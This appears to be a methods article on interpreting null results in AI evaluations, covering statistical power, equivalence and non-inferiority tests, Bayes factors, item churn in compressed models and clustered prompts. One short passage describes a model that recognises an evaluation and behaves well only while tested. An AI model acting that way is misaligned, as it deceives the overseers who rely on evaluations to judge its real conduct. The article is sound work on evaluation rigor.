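# Interpreting null results in evaluations of AI systems: masked effects and statistical power

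## What a null result is and what it can mean

An evaluation of an AI system is an experiment in which researchers run the system on a set of prompts or tasks, score its responses, and report a number, such as the share of correct answers or the rate of harmful ones. A null result is a finding of zero, or of a number statistically indistinguishable from zero. Null results are important in AI safety because many of the claims developers want to make are claims of absence, such as that a model does not help with weapons, that a new version is no less honest than the old one, or that safety training did not reduce accuracy. Whether a null result supports such a claim depends on what the evaluation could have detected if the claim were false.

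### Three forms of zero

The simplest null result is zero failures in some number of trials. For example, a red team (testers who search a system for weaknesses) sends a chatbot 500 requests for help with a crime, and the chatbot refuses all of them. Another form is zero difference between two models, or between two conditions for one model, as when an assistant gives wrong medical answers equally often in English and in Spanish. A third is zero correlation across test items or across models. For example, a researcher measures 20 models and finds that those with higher scores on a reasoning test flatter their users no more and no less than the others.

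Differences and correlations are rarely exactly zero, so a null result is usually a small number that the analyst cannot distinguish from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented comparison of two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". On HumanEval, a real coding test of 164 questions, Galleon scores 3.1 percentage points lower. The confidence interval runs from 7.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher. Because it includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual convention. Reporting this result as "no difference in coding" would leave out that the gap could be as large as seven points.

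### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model behaves worse when its instructions state that nobody is monitoring it. The developer writes 200 scenarios with this notice and 200 without it. The model misbehaves in 12 scenarios from each set, so the rate is 6% in both conditions and the difference is zero.

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, so the 6% is an *estimate* of the failure rate in that population. A different draw of 200 scenarios might have given 9 failures, or 16. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically moves from one draw to the next. For a rate p in n independent trials, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.06 × 0.94/200), or about 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their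 squared standard errors, here about 2.4 points.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. In the example it runs from about −4.7 to +4.7 points, so a developer who would care about a rise from 6% to over 10% has not ruled it out. If the assumptions behind the procedure hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. People very often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

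The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, assuming that there is no true effect and that everything else in the statistical model is correct. Analysts conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. In the example, the observed difference is exactly zero, so every possible result is at least that far from zero and p equals 1. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even when p is 1, many other hypotheses remain highly consistent with the data, so a p-value of 1 does not by itself show that there is no effect. The width of the interval, unlike the p-value, shows which hypotheses remain consistent.

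A *false negative* is a failure to detect an effect that exists. *Statistical power* is the probability that a design detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, so the false negative rate for that size is one minus the power. With 200 scenarios per condition, a true rise from 6% to 10% would produce a significant difference only about three times in ten, while a rise from 6% to 30% would almost always produce one.

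The last basic concept is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Two counts of 12 are about 4.5 times as probable if both true rates are 6% as they are if the true rates are 4% and 8%, which is modest evidence against a four-point gap. If the alternative is true rates of 5.5% and 6.5%, the ratio is only 1.1, which is hardly any evidence against a one-point gap. An observed difference of zero can therefore be some evidence against a large effect while barely counting against a small one.

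How analysts present a null result affects how people interpret it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistics. In one set of surveys, 39% of Australian university students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw the outcome of a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

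### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The standard warning about null results comes from medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find one. The paper's main example is a trial comparing the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. The investigators concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

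That trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the worthwhile difference existed. But a test at the 0.05 level also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The null result was therefore about 95% probable either way. The likelihood ratio was about 1, so the non-significant result gave no information about whether the worthwhile difference existed.

Underpowered null results are common even in research that other scientists have tried to replicate. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues re-analysed 15 null effects from a large project that repeated published cancer experiments. The project had counted 11 of the 15 as successful replications because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues point out that anyone can "replicate" a null result this way by running a study too small to detect an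 effect. They instead applied an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any effect is negligible, and defined "negligible" generously. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of studies passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

A null result is evidence of absence to the degree that the study would probably have detected the effect if it existed, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally. If a chatbot complied with one criminal request in ten, it would almost certainly comply at least once in 500 requests, so 500 refusals are excellent evidence that the rate is not one in ten. Higher power makes a null result stronger evidence. In a study with 80% power at the 0.05 level, a non-significant result has probability 0.20 if the effect exists at the stated size and 0.95 if there is no effect, so it is nearly five times as probable without the effect.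 With 95% power, it is 19 times as probable.

Those ratios apply to someone who knows only that the result was not significant. Once the data are available, the interval is the better guide. Greenland and colleagues warn against using power to interpret a finished study. They note that a test with 90% power against some alternative can return a non-significant result even when the data fit that alternative better than they fit zero. They also point out that 90% power does not mean a null result has a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance also depends on how plausible the effect was to begin with.

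In AI safety, the same reasoning is an argument against both trusting clean results too much and dismissing them. In a single-author preprint, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) computes the likelihood ratio for zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. She compares a given harm rate with half that rate because, she says, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

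- Between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. That barely differs from no evidence.
- Between 1% and 0.5%, it is about 0.07 times as probable under the higher rate, which makes it 14 times as probable under the lower one.

The same 520 refusals are therefore weak evidence about a rare harm and fairly strong evidence about a common one. The calculation assumes that the prompts are approximately independent trials. It also assumes that the prompts and scoring measure the harm in question, which no sample size can guarantee. The ratio depends on which two rates the analyst compares.

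### Four explanations of a zero

A null result can occur because there is no effect, the effect is too small for the design to detect, something masks the effect, or the evaluation tests the wrong thing. All four can produce the same numbers. The table shows how each could explain the result in the monitoring example, and what would happen if the developer ran 20,000 scenarios of the same kind per condition instead of 200.

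| Explanation | What might be true in the example | Result with 100 times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | The notice makes no difference to the model's behaviour | The interval narrows to about ±0.5 points around zero, and the conclusion is right |
| Effect too small for the design | The notice raises misbehaviour from 6% to 8%, and chance hid the rise | A difference of about 2 points appears, well clear of zero |
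| Masked effect | The notice raises misbehaviour in coding scenarios and lowers it by the same amount in office scenarios | The interval narrows around zero, and the effect stays hidden |
| Test of the wrong thing | The notice matters in long autonomous tasks, and every scenario is a single question | The interval narrows around zero, and the result has no bearing on long tasks |

More data fixes a null result only when the sample was too small to detect a real effect. If there is no effect, more data strengthens a correct conclusion, but if something masks the effect or the test is the wrong one, it makes a mistaken conclusion look more precise, which is arguably worse than leaving the confidence interval wide.

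Even when there is no effect, the interval never shrinks to a point. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, stresses that conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it, and points biologists to equivalence tests, intervals, likelihood ratios and Bayesian methods instead. In practice, an evaluator can hope to show that any effect is smaller than some stated size. Whether an effect below that size would matter is a separate question.

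Medicine has a well-known case of an effect too small for most individual trials to detect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five found a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value as a result. When researchers pooled the trials, they found a 22% reduction in mortality. Pooling can produce a significant result even when every study is null. Greenland and colleagues calculate that five studies, each with p = 0.10, give a combined p of 0.01. An AI developer who runs many small evaluations and finds nothing significant in any of them may likewise be missing an effect that the pooled results would show.

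A masked effect is a real relationship that does not appear in the observed association. In the table's example, two influences of opposite sign offset each other. Poor measurement can also mask an effect. If an automated grader labels many harmless responses as misbehaviour and misses many harmful ones, its errors shrink the observed difference between conditions. An evaluator has to look for these causes directly, by breaking results down into subgroups or by checking the grader against careful human labels.

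The last explanation concerns whether the test supports the claim. Kaur lists three conditions that an evaluation must meet before its result supports a claim about deployment. The sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise, the test inputs must represent the inputs the system will meet in use, and good performance must extend beyond the specific prompts in the test, so that passing reflects a property of the system and not merely that it has learned to pass. If a model had learned to refuse the published wording of 520 harmful requests, a test using those requests would meet neither of the last two conditions, however many times the evaluator ran it.

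Null results from red-teaming are especially hard to interpret because they depend so much on the testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red-teaming can miss important classes of risk, and that the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. If one team spends an afternoon attacking a system without success, the result partly reflects that team. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) asks under what conditions an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a system to misbehave, can be viewed as a measurement of the system's safety.

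Some null results can be described either as a masked effect or as a test of the wrong thing. This happens when a model recognises an evaluation and behaves well only while it lasts. The test could be said to mask how the model behaves in use, or to measure conduct under observation when the claim was about conduct in general. Either way, the evaluator has to change the evaluation, because adding more scenarios that the model recognises as tests will produce more of the same good behaviour.

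## Testing the claim that there is no effect worth caring about

An evaluator can at best show that an effect is smaller than some stated size, so to claim "no effect" they first have to state the smallest effect that would matter. This is called the *margin*, or the smallest effect of interest.

### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on the decision the evaluation is supposed to inform. In the monitoring example, suppose the developer would postpone the release if the notice that nobody is watching raised misbehaviour from 6% to 10%. The margin is then 4 percentage points. Another developer, who expects a million such sessions a month, might choose a margin of half a point because 4 points would mean 40,000 extra incidents a month. The right margin depends on how much harm an incident does, which can't be determined statistically.

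Some fields have conventional margins. Pawel and colleagues mention that cancer researchers commonly use an odds or hazard ratio of 1.3, and that drug bioequivalence studies use a ratio of 1.25. AI evaluators mostly have to derive a margin themselves, which takes some thought about consequences.

Evaluators also have to set the margin before they see the results. If they see an interval of ±3.9 points and then choose a margin of 4, they are guaranteed to find equivalence. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) mentions a proposal in psychology that an independent party should define or scrutinize the margin. This seems well suited to safety claims, because a developer that tests its own model benefits from a wide margin.

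### Two one-sided tests

A conventional significance test starts from the hypothesis of no effect, while an equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as the margin. The standard procedure is called *TOST*, for "two one-sided tests". With an observed difference d, a standard error SE and a margin m, the evaluator runs these two tests:

- To reject a true difference of +m or more, (m − d)/SE must exceed 1.645.
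- To reject a true difference of −m or less, (m + d)/SE must exceed 1.645.

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%. If both tests succeed, the evaluator concludes that the true difference lies between −m and +m. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided p-values.

The same rule can be checked on a plot by seeing whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate. A true effect cannot be both above +m and below −m, so only one of the tests can wrongly rule out an effect beyond the margin, and the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

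In the monitoring example, d is 0 and SE is about 2.4 points, so with a margin of 4 both ratios are 1.68 and p is 0.046. The result passes because the 90% interval, from −3.9 to +3.9, fits inside the margin. The 95% interval, from −4.7 to +4.7, includes a four-point rise. The two findings are consistent because requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margin is equivalent to running each test at the stricter 2.5% level.

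However, the test passed only because the same number of scenarios went wrong in both conditions. If one more had gone wrong in either condition, p would have been 0.07 and the test would have failed. Even if the notice has no effect on the model, a design with 200 scenarios per condition passes only about one time in ten.

### Non-inferiority and the four verdicts

A *non-inferiority* test is the half of TOST that checks only whether the new system is worse than the old one by the margin or more. This is enough for most release decisions. A developer who wants to know whether a new version gives more dangerous advice than the last has no reason to hold it back if its advice is much safer.

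An equivalence test is the right one when a difference in either direction would count against the claim. In the monitoring example, one such claim is that the model behaves the same whether or not it is watched. A model that misbehaved much *less* after reading the notice would also be reacting to it, perhaps because the notice looked like a trap.

An evaluator can test for a difference and for equivalence on the same data, which gives four possible combinations of results. In the drawing, each bracket is a 90% interval, and the vertical lines mark zero and a margin of 4 points.

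```
                                   -4       0      +4
Equivalent, no difference found     |   [---+---]   |
Equivalent, but different           |       | [---] |
Different, not equivalent           |       |   [---+-----]
Inconclusive                        |    [--+-------+---]
```

"Equivalent, but different" means that the effect is real but small. In a large enough evaluation, almost any change to a model will produce a detectable difference, and the evaluator uses the margin to avoid treating a trivial one as a problem. In the third row, there is an effect, but it may or may not be large enough to matter. Authors most often misreport the last row, because a difference test alone cannot distinguish it from the first.

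### Bayes factors

The main alternative to an equivalence test is the *Bayes factor*, an extension of the likelihood ratio. It compares zero with a range of possible effects rather than one specific alternative. The effects are weighted by a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each one seemed beforehand. Conventionally, a factor of 3 is "substantial" evidence and a factor of 10 is "strong".

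Pawel and colleagues give a formula for the case in which both the estimate and the prior are normal. If the prior is centred on zero and has standard deviation s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

√(1 + s²/SE²) × exp(−½ × d² × [1/SE² − 1/(SE² + s²)]).

When the observed difference is zero, the second part equals 1 and only the square root remains. For the monitoring example, that makes it easy to see how much the answer depends on s:

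| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for no effect |
| --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1.3 |
| 4 points | 2.0 |
| 10 points | 4.3 |
| 20 points | 8.5 |

Every row uses the same data. An analyst who expected only small effects learns almost nothing from the tie, while one who thought effects of 20 points quite possible gets fairly strong evidence for the null. The second analyst gave most of the weight to large effects, which the data contradict, so the alternative hypothesis as a whole predicts the data poorly. A vague prior therefore makes "no effect" easier to claim here, even though it may look cautious.

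A Bayes factor of this kind also tests a narrower hypothesis than TOST does, namely that the effect is exactly zero. Pawel and colleagues think asking which method is better is the wrong question. An equivalence test has known error rates, while a Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift someone's beliefs. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021), a reply in a debate over these methods, argues that an analyst can reverse-engineer either one almost exactly from the other. If that is right, choosing the method matters less than choosing the margin or the prior.

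### Published null results under both methods

With a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to what psychologists call a large effect, the equivalence test confirmed only 4 of the 15 null effects from the cancer replication project. Pawel and colleagues also computed Bayes factors for the same pairs of studies. Only 1 of the 15 met the threshold of 3 in both the original and the repeat.

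The re-analysts acknowledge that they chose the margin and the prior after the fact, and they report results for other choices. These results show that the low counts do not depend on a strict standard. Fewer than half of the pairs pass at any margin up to 1 standard deviation. The margin would have to exceed 2 standard deviations to match the 11 successes that the project counted by non-significance alone. The Bayesian analysis would need a prior standard deviation of almost 20, compared with the default of 2.

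Using the non-significance criterion, the project had counted two of the pairs as successes even though they differed in how well they supported the absence of an effect. In one pair, both studies were tiny and both estimates were large, with equivalence p-values of 0.75 and 0.88 and Bayes factors close to 1. In the other, the studies were larger and the estimates small. That pair narrowly failed the equivalence test, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, and its Bayes factors were 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect.

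The Bayes factor and the equivalence test can also disagree. In one set of experiments with 514 and 1,153 observations, the Bayes factor showed that the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero, while the equivalence test showed that they fitted comfortably within the margin. Together, these results give the "equivalent, but different" verdict. Pawel and colleagues found a similar disagreement in four pairs of studies from psychology and experimental philosophy. Three pairs met the non-significance criterion and had Bayes factors above 3 for no effect, but their intervals were too wide for equivalence at a margin of 0.2 on a correlation-like scale. The fourth pair passed the equivalence test, although its replication had found a significant effect.

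### When equivalence tests have low power

Inconclusive results are common because equivalence tests need a lot of data. The probability of passing depends on the distance between the true effect and the margin, measured in standard errors. Suppose a non-inferiority test has a 75% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. Halving the margin lowers that chance to 31%, and so does keeping the original margin when the true effect is half its size. If the true effect is zero, a full equivalence test on the same data passes 50% of the time with the original margin and never with the halved one.

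*Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) addresses this problem in a setting where researchers need a null result before they can continue. To estimate what a health policy did, economists often compare the change in outcomes among people it affected with the change among people it did not. The comparison is valid only if outcomes in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, so researchers check whether the trends differed before it began. Of 51 such papers in two leading medical journals, 18 tested for a difference in linear trends, and researchers usually treated p > 0.05 as evidence that the trends were parallel.

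An early version of the paper objected that replacing this test with an equivalence test would often leave too little power to rule out violations that matter. It suggested reporting which violations the interval excludes, without forcing a pass or a fail, and the current version keeps that reading of the interval. Each end of an ordinary 95% interval is the margin beyond which a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level would succeed. The developer in the monitoring example could write that the data exclude a rise of more than 4.7 points, and readers could apply their own margins.

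The current version is more favourable to formal testing, provided the margin limits the change in the estimated effect rather than the difference in slopes. Few people can say what difference in slopes is tolerable. Bilinski and Hatfield therefore estimate the policy's effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing them to diverge, and test whether the two estimates differ by less than the margin. If the divergence is linear, the estimates differ by the slope difference times half the number of time periods, so a slope difference of only 0.2 points per period shifts the estimated effect by 2 points over 20 periods. They find that the test has high power when the trends are parallel or nearly so, and when the margin is tied to a treatment effect that the study was large enough to detect.

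The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) calls equivalence tests an improvement because a lack of data alone cannot produce a pass. It adds that passing one does not guarantee a valid confidence interval for the policy's effect. An evaluator who uses an equivalence test as a preliminary check for another claim therefore can't assume that a pass makes that claim valid.

### Compressed language models

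AI developers often make equivalence claims when they compress a model, usually by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The compressed version typically comes with a statement such as "negligible degradation" and two benchmark scores that differ by a fraction of a point. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint from August 2026, examines the evidence for such statements.

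Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one benchmark task and giving the result for every item. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy differed by a median of 2.2 percentage points, but a median of 12% of items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This second figure, the *churn*, is about five times the first. Calculating the ratio within each comparison and then taking the median gives 3.85.

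In 145 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A report that accuracy had not changed would have been correct, even though the outcome changed on a third of the questions.

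Churn determines how noisy the net difference is, and therefore how many items an equivalence test needs. Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal behaviour. A model could pass an equivalence test on accuracy with a churn of 30%, and a user who relies on particular answers would rightly consider it a different model. Anyone claiming that two models are interchangeable should set a margin for churn itself.

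Singh tested each comparison for a difference and for equivalence within 2 points. The published counts come in two groups, and combining them gives the number of comparisons with each verdict:

| Verdict | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Equivalent, no difference found | 110 |
| Equivalent, but different | 11 |
| Different, not shown to be equivalent | 379 |
| Inconclusive | 1,207 |

About 71% of the comparisons are inconclusive. The results are public records that people chose to upload, including one vendor's tests of its own releases, so the percentage describes the publicly available evidence, not compression in general. It is still striking given how routinely people in the field claim "no meaningful loss".

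Singh also audited 17 published equivalence claims from method papers, model cards and vendor documentation, 16 of which were eligible. None of the 16 included a margin stated in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a result, such as a recovery percentage, rather than a margin. Item-level outputs for the relevant tasks were not released for any of them, so outsiders could not rerun the comparisons. Five had too little reported data for any numerical assessment.

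For the remaining 11 claims, Singh supplied a margin of 2 points and estimated the churn from similar models. With these values, ten of the evaluations were large enough, and whether the eleventh was depended on the assumed churn. The audit mainly shows that the claims had no stated standard to meet. It therefore does not show that they are false, or even that most of the evaluations were too small. Singh's proposed fix is a reporting standard that begins with a declared margin.

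### Checking a sample size

One of Singh's examples compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the compression methods GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, averaged over five runs of the compression procedure, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems were right with GPTQ and wrong with AWQ, and 8.54% were the reverse, for a churn of 17.66%. Which method scored higher also depended on the random sample of text used for calibration.

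How many items would it take to show that the two versions are equivalent within 2 points? Both answer the same items, so each item contributes a difference of −1, 0 or +1. If the true net difference is zero, the variance of that contribution equals the churn, and the standard error for n items is √(0.1766/n). Singh then uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730.

The value 1.645 is for tests at the 5% level, and 0.842 is supposed to provide 80% power, because a standard normal variable is below 0.842 with probability 0.80. But the formula gives too small a number. TOST succeeds only if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors inside *both* margins. When the true difference is zero, the probability of that is

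power = P(|Z| < m/SE − 1.645),

where Z is a standard normal variable. With 2,730 items, m/SE is 2.487, so Z has to fall between −0.842 and +0.842. It lands above that range 20% of the time and below it another 20%, which leaves a power of 60%.

To reach 80%, the evaluator can afford only a 10% chance of failure on each side. The corresponding value is 1.282, and the calculation becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 3,780.

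Singh's figure of 2,730 is right for a non-inferiority test, which checks the difference against only one bound. For an equivalence test, the correction adds 39% to every requirement that assumes a true difference of zero. The median requirement across the 1,707 comparisons rises from 1,855 items to about 2,570. In the audit, any evaluation that cleared its threshold by less than 39% would fall short. The one borderline case, the paper that introduced GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010 before the correction. It would need about 2,780 after it.

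After the correction, detecting a difference takes fewer items than certifying equivalence at the same margin, the opposite of what Singh says. A two-sided test needs about 3,460 items to detect a true difference of 2 points with 80% power, while certifying equivalence needs 3,780. Pawel and colleagues likewise note that showing an effect is absent typically takes a larger sample than showing it is present.

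The correction strengthens Singh's main point about the example. A single run on 1,000 items has a 90% interval of about ±2.2 points, which is wider than the margin, so it could not have established equivalence even if the two scores had been identical. Singh also points out that the number of items needed grows quickly when the true difference is not zero. If the true gap were the observed 0.58 points, 80% power would require about 5,400 items. With a true gap of zero, halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

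### A margin that may be too wide

An evaluator can avoid these difficulties by choosing a wide margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight kinds of puzzle are direct translations, produced with the same generator and settings, with 2,400 items in each language. Among the twelve models that scored high enough overall for a useful comparison, English scores ranged from 2.7 points below Korean scores to 5.0 points above. The researchers had set a margin of 10 points in advance, and all twelve models passed the equivalence test after a correction for multiple testing.

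They also looked at three of the puzzle types for which the English and Korean items matched one to one. There, four models showed a significant difference between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. Choi and colleagues describe these as statistically distinguishable but practically equivalent. The form of the argument is correct, and it is exactly what an equivalence test is for. (The four significance tests are uncorrected, and none would survive a correction for twelve models. But on the full set of translated puzzles, the gaps for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B are more than three standard errors from zero.)

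Scores within 10 points of each other may not be "practically equivalent". The researchers took the 10-point margin from their calibration procedure, in which they adjusted each puzzle until a reference model's accuracy was within 10 points of a target. The margin therefore reflects how precisely they could set the difficulty, not what a Korean-speaking user would notice. The procedure also required neighbouring difficulty levels to be at least 10 points apart, so a language effect just under the margin could be nearly as large as a step from "easy" to "medium".

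The published scores show how permissive this test is. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on the English puzzles and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%. Under this test, the two models would be equivalent, which few people choosing between them would accept. Solar-100B scored 14.7% in English, and with enough data it could lose more than half of its correct answers in Korean and still pass.

The published accuracies let a reader test other margins. If we treat the items as independent and don't correct for multiple tests, ten of the twelve models pass at 5 points and only two pass at 3. The exceptions at 5 points are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which falls from 49.5% in English to 44.5% in Korean, and Qwen3.5-27B. Choi and colleagues caution that equivalence within 10 points does not imply equal accuracy. Their data support the claim that translation has no *drastic* effect on these puzzles. For a developer deciding whether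 a model is good enough to release in Korean, a margin of 3 to 5 points seems easier to defend, and at 3 points the evaluation is inconclusive for most of the models.

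## How much data a comparison needs

The developer in the monitoring example could have worked out in advance that 200 scenarios per condition were too few. If the model misbehaves in 6% of scenarios without the notice, that design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the true rate with the notice is about 14% or more. That difference of roughly 8 percentage points is the design's *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Detecting a rise from 6% to 10% with the same power takes about 720 scenarios per condition.

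### Deriving the formula

Miller gives a formula for two systems that answer the same n items, and it works equally well for one system under two conditions. He splits a system's score on an item into two parts. One is x, the average score the system would get over endless attempts at that item. The other is the random deviation of a particular attempt from that average, which has an average variance of σ². If systems A and B attempt each item K_A and K_B times, the standard error (SE) of the average difference between them is √(V/n), where

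V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 SE from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ and lands above δ − 0.84 SE 80% of the time. For 80% power, δ − 0.84 SE therefore has to equal the threshold of 1.96 SE, which gives

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n), or n = 7.85 × V/δ².

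A true effect of 1.96 standard errors reaches significance only about half the time, so an evaluation can't reliably detect an effect as small as the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

ω² is the variance of the gap x_A − x_B across items. If some questions are much harder than others but equally hard for both systems, the gap is constant and ω² is zero. The σ² terms measure the randomness within items. With right-or-wrong scoring, each is the average of x(1 − x) over the items, so items that a system always passes or always fails add nothing to its term.

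The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes the multiplier 7.85 to 10.5, and 95% power makes it 13.0, which means 66% more items. For an evaluator who hopes to publish a null result, the stronger evidence may well be worth the cost. A stricter significance level, which evaluators need when they run many tests, also raises the multiplier. (An equivalence test has its own multiplier, as in the example of the two compressed models.)

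Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier evaluations in which the systems answered each question several times, because one answer per question isn't enough to separate variation between questions from randomness in the answers to each question.

### What repeated sampling buys

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, scored right or wrong. Each model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so σ² is 1/6 for both. He sets ω² to 1/9, the significance level to 5% and the power to 80%. Increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

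Recomputing these figures from the stated inputs gives 13.3 and 7.6 points, a trivial discrepancy. There is a larger one in ω², which Miller sets to 1/9 and says follows from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success. A correlation of 0.5 actually gives 1/12, and 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the two minimum detectable effects would be 12.9 and 6.8 points. This error doesn't affect the formula, and the table keeps Miller's 1/9.

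| Answers per question, each model | V | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.444 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 0.278 | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 0.194 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 0.144 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 0.114 | 6.7 points |
| No limit | 0.111 | 6.6 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats, because repeated sampling reduces only the σ² terms. Once these are small compared with ω², more repeats barely lower the minimum detectable effect. Ten answers to each of 198 questions take about as much computation as one answer to each of 1,980 questions, but the larger set would lower the minimum detectable effect to 4.2 points. Repeats are therefore useful mainly when new questions are expensive to write.

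Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for more tasks in some tests of AI agents. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks, with 10 attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Results on such tasks have almost no randomness between attempts, so repeating them does little to reduce noise.

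When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability it assigns to the right answer as the score, which removes the σ² terms without repeated sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, for this purpose. If a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every other chance into 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling cannot reduce it. The model's average score at temperature zero may also differ from its average at the temperature people will use.

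### What pairing buys

The covariance term in ω² exists only because both systems answer the same questions. With separate sets of questions it disappears, and in Miller's example ω² rises from 1/9 to 1/6. The minimum detectable effect then rises from 13.3 to 14.1 percentage points with one answer per question, and from 7.6 to 8.9 points with ten. Pairing the systems on the same questions helps more with ten answers because repeated sampling has already removed most of the noise that pairing can't reduce.

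For right-or-wrong outcomes with one attempt each, V is the churn minus the square of the net difference. Suppose the monitoring developer runs every scenario twice, once with the notice and once without. The model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios with the notice and 6% without it, and 4.2% of scenarios go wrong both times. That leaves 5.8% that go wrong only with the notice and 1.8% that go wrong only without it, so the churn is 7.6%. The developer needs about 365 scenarios for 80% power. The unpaired design needs 720 per condition, or 1,440 in total. Pairing halves the number of runs and cuts the number of scenarios the developer has to write by three quarters.

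A paired comparison needs less data only if the item-level results are kept. If two developers publish only their total scores, a reader has to use the unpaired formula even if both used the same questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes *evalstats*, a software package that preferentially reports intervals on paired differences for this reason.

### Templates, paraphrases and other clusters

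So far we have assumed that the items are independent. But evaluators often produce hundreds of prompts from a few dozen ideas by filling in templates, paraphrasing, translating, or asking several questions about one passage. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse another, so the second version adds less information than a new request would.

Suppose each cluster has m items, every item's score has variance s², and any two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the cluster's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which equals m × s² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the items were independent, it would be m × s². The ratio of the first variance to the second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. The *effective sample size* is the number of items divided by the design effect.

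With 10 items per cluster and a within-cluster correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts provide as much information as about 526 independent ones. Adding variants to the same clusters has limited benefit, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ. If a red team writes 20 harmful requests and paraphrases each one 25 ways, the resulting 500 prompts provide as much information as about 38 independent requests when the correlation is 0.5. The same calculation applies to repeated sampling. Ten answers to one question form a cluster of ten, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

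Ordinary benchmarks can have large design effects. Miller compares the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores with and without a correction for clustering. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the correction roughly triples the standard error, which implies an effective sample of about 1,000 questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increases the standard error by only 10%.

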